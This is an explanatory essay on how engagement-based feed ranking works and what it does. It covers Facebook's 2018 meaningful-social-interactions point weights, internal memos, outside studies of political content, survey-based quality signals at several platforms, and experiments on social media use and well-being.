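For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", 5 for a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. A reply to an event invitation earned 15 points according to Metz, and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook could multiply the points by a number reflecting how close the two people were, for example 0.5 if their only connection was belonging to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

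Here are two invented posts, scored without the multipliers:

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 likes = 40 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | none | 20 reactions = 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 15 comments = 450 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | none | 8 reshares = 40 |
| Total | | 100 | 600 |

The photo has 42 interactions and the divisive post has 53, but the divisive post scores six times as much. Comments from 15 people earn it 450 points, three-quarters of its total, and would earn the same whether those people were congratulating each other or trading insults. The multipliers reduce the gap, but the divisive post would still win by 180 to 100 if all its interactions came from strangers and all the photo's came from friends and counted in full. Because the feed ranked posts by predicted interactions,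 a post likely to start an argument could move up the feed before the argument began.

Even being "friends" on Facebook was only a rough guide to closeness. In a May 2018 presentation that Gizmodo later released, a Facebook employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to accepting a friend request, because the feed would hide posts from anyone the user found dull. A friend, in this account, had become someone who might one day share something interesting. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

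At least one employee saw the problem with the weights before the launch. According to a news report carried by Canal Meio, the employee pointed out that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would probably get angry reactions and so be shown to more people. Colleagues replied that this was possible but that the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait.

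### Less time, more comments and a worse feed

Facebook's best-known cut in time spent came before MSI launched. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that it had reduced the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That is just over two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) put the reduction at roughly 5% of all time spent and credited the News Feed overhaul, which was announced in January, after the quarter had ended. Daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time that quarter, from 185 million to 184 million. The figures show that Facebook was willing to give up some minutes, which it could afford to do because its revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier.

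Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined after the launch, as Facebook had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz describes an even more positive internal note from November 2019, which listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the things MSI had increased during 2018. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but neither includes the figures needed to check this.

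Facebook had introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI) as an alternative to maximising use, but its teams still judged the metric partly by how often people visited. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

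Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But according to the memos, the extra weight on comments and reshares did more harm than the emphasis on close connections did good.

### Publishers and parties adapt

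Publishers lost traffic, as Mosseri had warned. The audience-measurement firm Comscore found that visits fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive work still spread, while its articles about self-care and animals did poorly. An article titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

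Peretti had an obvious interest in changing the formula, but Facebook's own analysis supported part of his complaint. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher compared the content Facebook was showing its users to fast food.

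Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In an April 2019 report, company researchers wrote that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

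These accounts are useful because the people who changed the posts explained why, but those people are interested parties. A campaign team that has decided to attack its opponents may prefer to blame Facebook, and the Polish figures are one team's estimate of its own output. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages. That figure covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, when Spaniards had many reasons to be angry besides Facebook's ranking system.

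### Downstream MSI

Facebook's integrity team, whose job included reducing false and harmful content, began focusing on reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later concentrated on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that other people would comment on it or share it along a chain of reshares.

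A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a woman will reshare a post without comment, and a reshare is worth 5 points. Her own reshare adds an expected 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points to the post's score in her feed. Now suppose that such a reshare usually leads to 300 points' worth of comments and reactions from people further along. Counting those adds 0.02 × 300 = 6 points, so nearly all of the score comes from other people's expected responses. She might not want to see the post herself. The numbers and the exact formula are invented, but the incentive follows from Facebook's description of the feature.

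In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In a memo that April, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

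MSI was supposed to measure meaningful interaction. The integrity team had evidence that some of the interactions it counted came with misinformation. If so, a fall in MSI might have been an improvement, but Zuckerberg treated it as a drawback when he set that condition.

### The angry reaction

Facebook was more willing to change the weight of the angry emoji, though it took more than two years. Its researchers found in November 2019 that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions appeared more often on false or toxic posts about politics and health than on other posts about those subjects. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face. A researcher pointed out that this would show the user more posts like the ones they disliked, because Facebook then gave an angry reaction four times the weight of a like.

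In January 2020 the company decided to lower the weight of all the reactions but keep them equal, because some staff were wary of judging people's emotions. The angry face fell to 1.5 points, and then to zero in a revision approved that September, which gave "love" and "care" 2 points each and "haha", "wow" and "sad" 1 each. A planning document from July records that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

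Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report on the Haugen documents, wrote that after Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were just as active on Facebook as before.

Some coverage nevertheless exaggerated the angry emoji's importance. The Cato Institute noted that Facebook had given the same extra weight to "love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so across Facebook as a whole the formula promoted affection far more than anger. The angry emoji could still have had a large effect on political posts, where the mix of reactions was different. But comments carried much more weight than either emoji. In the example above, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the divisive post's score from 600 points to 500, which is still five times the family photo's score.

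Facebook could demote a post it considered harmful by cutting its score in half, but some posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook never accepted that MSI had been a mistake. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said the purpose was to encourage conversations between family and friends, which research had found to be better for people. The spokesperson also said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage.

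The point about history is true, but Facebook's employees had made a narrower claim. They had written that MSI was rewarding worse political posts, which could be true even if it added nothing to polarisation in the country at large. The research supported the point about well-being for close friends, but MSI also gave points for arguments between strangers. Backstrom's argument is the strongest of the three. YouTube's video makers had adapted to watch time within months, and some publishers would no doubt have adapted to any replacement for MSI. His argument explains why Facebook needed an integrity team, but not why the company declined to apply that team's proposal more widely.

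In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider its teams successful if their changes increased problematic content along with engagement. Removing downstream MSI for civic and health posts fits that statement. Stepanov's memo does not fit it well, because Zuckerberg's condition for other subjects concerned the loss of interactions.

### Evidence from outside the company

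The internal documents show what Facebook's staff believed and proposed. They are weaker evidence of how much MSI changed political content, partly because A/B tests can't capture the whole effect. If a Polish party writes more attacks in response to MSI, users on the old ranking system see those attacks too, because both groups draw on the same supply of posts. A comparison between the groups would miss that part of the effect. Researchers outside the company have instead studied how posts and engagement changed over time.

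For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) persuaded 1,115 Americans to share lists of the Pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts from a random tenth of those Pages and groups. They used a language model to classify the posts as political or non-political, and used data from the years before January 2018 to project what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a projected share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts hardly changed, which implies that the number of non-political posts fell.

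Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook filtered out dull non-political posts while political ones survived because people argued about them. But they measured what Pages and groups published, not what appeared in people's feeds. Their result fits better with non-political Pages posting less, perhaps because their posts reached fewer people. A projection from earlier years also cannot account for the pandemic or the 2020 election, so the first-year figure is more reliable, though that year also included congressional elections.

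*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) studied links to 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement with them fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020, which matches the account in Facebook's memos. After the 2018 change, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on grew moderately, as did the share of clicks that went to low-quality sites. Both then declined until early 2020.

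Fraxanet and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. The most partisan users were the most likely to comment, and the most partisan conservatives also read more low-quality sites. Extra points for comments would therefore lift the posts those users liked, which would attract more comments in turn. But in early 2020 Facebook apparently reduced the weight of reshares, and although engagement fell, the partisan gap and the low-quality share rose again, by more than before. They suggest that comments may have mattered relatively more once reshares counted for less. However, the pandemic began at the same time, and they say they can't separate its effects from those of Facebook's change with their data.

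A third study, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah's *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (2022), points to a partisan effect. It tracked more than a thousand local party organisations in the United States and found that Republican Pages began to get many more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones near the end of 2018. Although Democrats posted more, people shared local Republican posts 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019, about twice as often as Democratic ones, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022).

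The same parties saw no such jump on Twitter, which is evidence against a general surge in Republican enthusiasm. But the jump came several months after MSI launched, around the time of the congressional elections. A later adjustment to the formula or something else that happened only on Facebook could explain the delay. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes Reuning as saying that nobody could determine the cause without seeing the algorithm.

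Experiments avoid the problem of timing, and in 2020 Meta let academics run some on its users. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the ranked feed contained less political content overall than a chronological feed, less from moderate sources, and less from sources that Facebook considered untrustworthy. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) likewise reports that the chronological feed showed people more from moderate friends. These results complicate the idea that ranking simply fills feeds with bad politics. They don't show whether MSI was better or worse than the formula it replaced, because the experiments compared ranked and chronological feeds two years after the change.

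Together, the outside studies make it likely that political content became more prominent after January 2018, and they are consistent with the internal warnings about what MSI rewarded. None of them measures how much of the change the formula caused.

### Revisions and a retreat from political news

Facebook kept MSI and continued to adjust it. The revision that set the angry face to zero was also meant to exclude "bad interactions", such as deleted or single-character comments. Employees replied to the announcement that the metric could still be gamed by offering a discount code to anyone who commented "OK" or "Yes".

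The formula still counted actions after each revision, though Facebook changed which ones counted and by how much. Switching from minutes to comments corrected one fault of time spent, since someone who silently watches videos for an hour adds many minutes and no comments. But Facebook could not learn from comment counts whether people were glad to have had the conversation. It asked some of them in surveys and used the answers elsewhere in its ranking, but the formula gave a comment 30 points whether or not they were glad.

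Facebook later relied less on such counts for political content. In February 2021 it began to reduce political content in the feed, and that August said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had made a similar argument in 2020. In October 2021 a spokesperson said that the goal of MSI had not changed and that the company continually updated its formula.

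The retreat affected news organisations more than most earlier changes had. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American outlets and found that reactions to the posts fell substantially over those years, although the outlets kept posting. Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, and the decline stopped.

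## Platforms try surveys and quality ratings, 2015 to 2026

Platforms can ask people whether they valued a post. By early 2016 Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day how much they had wanted to see particular posts, and it used the answers to help rank posts for everyone else. Survey answers and trained reviewers' ratings are non-engagement signals, meaning evidence of quality that is not a count of use. These signals can show things that counts miss. Meta, for example, has noticed people liking a post and then asking to see fewer posts like it.

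### From a few answers to a score for every video

The main obstacle is that platforms get very few answers compared with the number of posts people see. A company therefore has to estimate what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos:

1. Each day the software picks some viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video the person has just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
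2. Meta weights the answers to make up for people who respond less. If regular visitors answered four times as often as occasional ones, for instance, each occasional visitor's answer would have to count four times as much.
3. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the predictions that the main ranking system already makes about what the person will do.
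4. The model then estimates, for any person and any video, the chance of a yes.
5. The ranking formula takes that estimate as one input among many. A high score lifts the video modestly and a low one pushes it down.

The company still has to decide how much the survey should count. Suppose it scores each video by adding the predicted seconds of viewing to *w* times the predicted chance of a yes. For one person, video A is predicted to get 40 seconds of viewing and a 20% chance of a yes, and video B 25 seconds and a 70% chance. A scores 40 + 0.2*w* and B scores 25 + 0.7*w*, so B ranks first only if *w* is above 30. If *w* is 10, the person still sees A first, even though the company could truthfully say that it uses survey answers to rank videos.

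Meta had previously guessed people's interests by rules of thumb. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches those rules identified, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports that retention also improved but gives no figure. The ratings came from the same kind of survey that the model was trained to predict, so they are good evidence that Meta improved survey ratings but weak evidence that survey ratings were the right goal.

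### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube introduced "valued watch time", which adds a condition to its old measure, in the same post in which it conceded that not all watch time is equal. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and YouTube checks the model against answers held out of the training data.

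These predictions affect what people see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review by Tom Cunningham and nine colleagues, cites a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues that describes YouTube ranking videos partly by predicted survey answers. YouTube has said much less about how this affected valued watch time.

YouTube has been more open about a related change, in which it ranked videos lower if its software classed them as trashy or tabloid-style. Goodrow reported in Doerr's book that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a group without the change. Platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short could easily have led YouTube to reject this change.

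### Facebook asks whether a post is good for the world

Facebook asked people whether a post was worth their time and built models to predict the answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, it used those predictions to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

That year Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, a question that invites people to think about a post's effect on others as well as their own enjoyment. An internal analysis found that the posts with the widest reach got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Facebook then trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and demoted the posts it picked out. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that people in the test saw less objectionable material but also opened Facebook less often. Facebook launched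 a weaker version that left more of the objectionable posts in place and did not reduce visits. It let the survey change the ranking only as far as visits did not fall, much as Zuckerberg had refused to trade away meaningful social interactions a few months earlier.

### Whether quality costs a platform its users

A fall in visits during a short test may not last. The best public evidence on this is in the review by Cunningham and colleagues, who drafted 20 propositions about ranking, discussed them at an eight-hour workshop of 18 people, and then gathered what public evidence they could find for each.

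Some of the evidence supports ranking by predicted engagement. Platforms that kept a group of users on a chronological feed found that the group used the product much less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. At Twitter, the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If a company stopped predicting engagement altogether, people would probably use its product much less.

But the participants also generally believed that many quality ratings increase long-term retention. They used the term for scores that don't depend on who is viewing the item, such as a paid reviewer's verdict or a software estimate of whether a link is clickbait. Facebook once stopped using several of these ratings to rank posts for a random group of users, including ratings that filtered out clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, the group was more active than other users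 by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

The evidence is thin, however. It includes only two published cases, Facebook's and YouTube's, and the review doesn't give the size of Facebook's two-year effect. Much of the rest is what participants remembered or believed about data that their employers have not released. The Facebook result also depended mostly on clickbait and advertising farms, which people soon learn to resent. Demoting an entertaining insult about a politician might not have the same benefit.

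The case for surveys is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention. In the body of the review, they report only that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with retention. They add that other surveys did not, and that they knew of no clear public evidence.

Few companies can produce long-term evidence. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms never keep a comparison group for longer than a quarter. Companies also often tie performance reviews to engagement, so a team may miss several bonuses if its work takes two years to show a benefit.

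### What Twitter users said they wanted

In March 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, asked outside researchers to help the company measure the "health" of public conversation. He pointed to four indicators from the non-profit group Cortico: whether people pay attention to the same subjects, whether they agree on the facts, how varied their opinions are and how receptive they are to one another. Twitter received more than 230 proposals and chose two that July. It never announced that it was using a score from either project to rank tweets.

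Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, gave it the goal of maximising "unregretted user minutes". In January 2025 he wrote that too much negativity was being pushed on X, which increased the time people spent there but not their unregretted time. The measure is similar to valued watch time, and it would leave out the minutes someone spends watching videos past midnight and later regrets. Unlike YouTube, X has not explained how it decides which minutes count. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

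In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well that kind of ranking matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. People choose whom to follow, so a difference between the two lists should mostly reflect the ranking.

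Participants rated the tweets from both lists in random order. They judged each tweet author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference in ratings between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

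| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

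The ranking also made readers feel a little happier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. These differences were modest, but the result for political tweets conflicted with what time spent had suggested.

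Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets a person rated 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those Twitter selected, and fewer of them attacked the other side.

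Nearly all of the improvement in the simulated feed came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Giving people what they asked for might therefore make their feeds more pleasant but also more likely to agree with them. This problem may be fixable, because when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more from their own side.

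Nobody used this feed, and Milli and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance. They could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

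Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a related gap after Musk took over. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and obeying rules, and had a language model label the values in posts. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in the posts that X's ranking promoted from the same accounts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

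Replies are probably why X's feed fits people's values poorly. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, presumably because they were often arguing. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, similar to Facebook's 30 points for a comment. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they want a causal test of the explanation. If it holds up, X could make its feed fit people's values better by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone.

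### Five other ways to rank a feed

Unlike those two studies, the experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what people saw, for six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X. Two alternatives reordered posts by software ratings of qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted people in both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

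Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States. People spent only 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. They spent 19 seconds more on X, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

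However, an index of users' experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Well-being did not change. A feed can evidently be slightly better for a country's politics while being slightly worse for the person reading it, which makes it difficult for a company to combine both in a single quality score. The version that lowered outrage came closest to avoiding this conflict, since it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's reported experiences.

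The experiment covered only computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the extra seconds on X may not mean that people used it more overall. Stray and colleagues also suspect that the experiment underestimated the effects, because journalists and politicians had no reason to change what they posted for a few thousand people with an extension. The Polish party's turn to negative posts on Facebook supports this suspicion.

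### What surveys get wrong

Surveys have the advantage that they can go to a random sample of users, whereas a small number of very active people produce most of the likes and comments on a platform. But the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. A company can correct for differences in age, region and past activity by weighting the answers, but not for traits it hasn't recorded, such as how much someone dislikes being interrupted.

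Predicting the missing answers is also hard. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Accuracy also differed between topics, such as cats and politics. A model this rough may rely on superficial cues. If it learned that people give five stars to videos with calm narration, it would promote calm narration, and video makers would soon use more of it. Where the inputs are predictions of engagement, as at Meta, the survey model may also reintroduce some of the old bias.

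Small changes in a survey's wording can greatly affect the results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often got noticeably different answers depending on whether they asked users if a post made them angry or if it might make others angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

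This sensitivity also gives the company some control over the results. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey helped the company defend a decision but added little independent evidence about what users valued.

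People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be, saying they want documentaries and then watching fights. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over statements for reasons like this. But people who are surveyed between two videos have little time to reflect, so their answers may be closer to quick reactions than to considered preferences.

Few people change their settings, though doing so might seem a more deliberate way to express a preference. When Instagram users had to choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did, but 35% left the counts hidden when Instagram hid them by default. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people wanted to see the counts.

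Surveys are still useful because their errors differ from those of behaviour counts. Twitter could not have learned from its logs that people wanted fewer of the political tweets it chose for them, because the logs showed people spending more time there.

### Return visits become the goal

Platforms have adopted surveys unevenly. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop already used predicted survey answers, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which looked at a wider range of services, called the practice "far from pervasive". Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, has promoted it most openly. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that engagement alone can surface the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reported. Pinterest surveys users in its app and has people label the quality of content, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest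 shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. It asks users about "inspiration" and "personal relevance", and uses the answers to check new ranking models before launch. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes this approvingly but reports no measured benefit to users.

Recent papers by the platforms' engineers put more emphasis on retention, or whether people come back. Retention is hard to use directly in ranking because, if someone returns on Thursday, the company can't easily tell which of the 200 posts they saw on Tuesday brought them back. It therefore needs a proxy it can observe immediately, and a survey can serve as one.

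In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a Meta survey question that asks people, straight after a video, how likely they are to return to the platform to view more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, along with separate samples for "worth your time" and for how well a video matched people's interests. The new question predicted whether someone would return the next day better than either of the other two. Its answers had a correlation of 0.63 with those for "worth your time", so the two overlap but are not interchangeable. In a 14-day A/B test, engagement, retention and content quality all improved when Meta's ranking included predictions of how people would answer the new question.

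That is some of the public evidence on surveys and retention that was missing in 2024. But fourteen days is short, given that Facebook's unfiltered users were more active after a month and less active after two years. The change of question matters more. "Was this video worth your time?" is about the viewer's benefit, even if people answer it carelessly. Someone asked "Will you come back for more?" is predicting their own use, and could honestly answer "very likely" about a habit they are trying to break.

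Pinterest's engineers looked for behaviour that could serve as a proxy for long-term engagement. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers tested about a thousand combinations of actions to see which preceded that change. Saving images and following a chain of related ones were good signs. Clicking and glancing across many subjects also seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one when the researchers controlled for how much each person had seen. Pinterest now rewards the deeper actions and penalises images that people open and abandon within a second or so. In A/B tests, both engagement and retention rose.

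This measures behaviour better than a raw count of clicks and would have detected YouTube's misleading thumbnails, but it still measures use. Wang and colleagues also found that people came back sooner after long sessions than after short ones. With 20 minutes as the cutoff, the difference was about 2.7 hours. They acknowledge that the finding is observational. Keen users would probably stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest showed them. A ranking based on that link would again favour long sessions, this time to increase retention.

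Some people with long experience inside platforms reject the idea that companies care only about engagement. A group of them argued in Lawfare that a company that wants to last has to consider whether people have healthy and enjoyable connections. Platforms' growing interest in retention partly supports this argument, since a company that looks a year ahead has reason to drop clickbait. But it has less reason to help people who would be better off visiting less often.

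Retention should be most closely linked to value where customers pay. Netflix's subscribers can cancel, and the company doesn't depend on showing them frequent advertisements. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used data on two million Netflix users to estimate what its recommendations contribute. They calculated that showing everyone the most popular titles instead would reduce engagement by 12%, and random recommendations would reduce it by 16%. They treated engagement as a strong proxy for value to Netflix because it is associated with satisfaction and retention. They expected higher retention to reflect some benefit to viewers too, but declined to make precise claims about how much the recommendations were worth to viewers.

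## Why more use need not mean more benefit: experiments and models, 2018 to 2026

Economists have tried to find out what social media is worth to people by getting them to use less of it and checking whether they were better off.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a randomly chosen group deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Because the group was chosen at random, the experiment could test cause and effect, which the Moment survey could not.

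The people who left were less active online, and spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their well-being also improved. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, put the gain at 0.09 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. They estimate that psychological treatments such as self-help or group training improve well-being by roughly two and a half to four times as much.

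The brief also reports a 2025 study in which five additional weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The two indexes differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but both are small improvements from using social media less.

After the four weeks, people in the 2018 experiment still used Facebook much less and put a lower price on access to it. They may have discovered that they had overrated Facebook, or they may have wanted it less because the habit had weakened. Either way, the price people ask for giving up something they use every day may be higher than its benefit to them.

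The experiment would look like a pure loss to someone who counted only minutes on Facebook. That measure leaves out the gain in well-being, though people also gave up something useful, since their knowledge of the news fell. The timing may also have mattered, because political posts are probably most tiresome just before an election.

### Bonuses, limits and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to estimate how much of people's use goes beyond what they want. They defined addiction as the combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a lack of self-control, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

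In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. That group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after that. If the money had been their only reason to cut down, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

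To test self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit on the spot. Participants got no reward for using the tool, but 78% of those who had it set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, though people who expect to stop when they mean to would have little reason to do so.

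The researchers estimated that poor self-control accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed because it includes the long-term effect of habit. Someone who uses the apps less this month will want them less next month, so the reduction grows until it settles at a new level. The researchers calculated that level with a model, assuming, among other things, that habits fade at a steady rate. They also assumed that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, which makes the estimate conservative.

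A company that measures time spent counts those 48 minutes the same as any others. Individuals also varied widely around that average. According to the 2026 brief, poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

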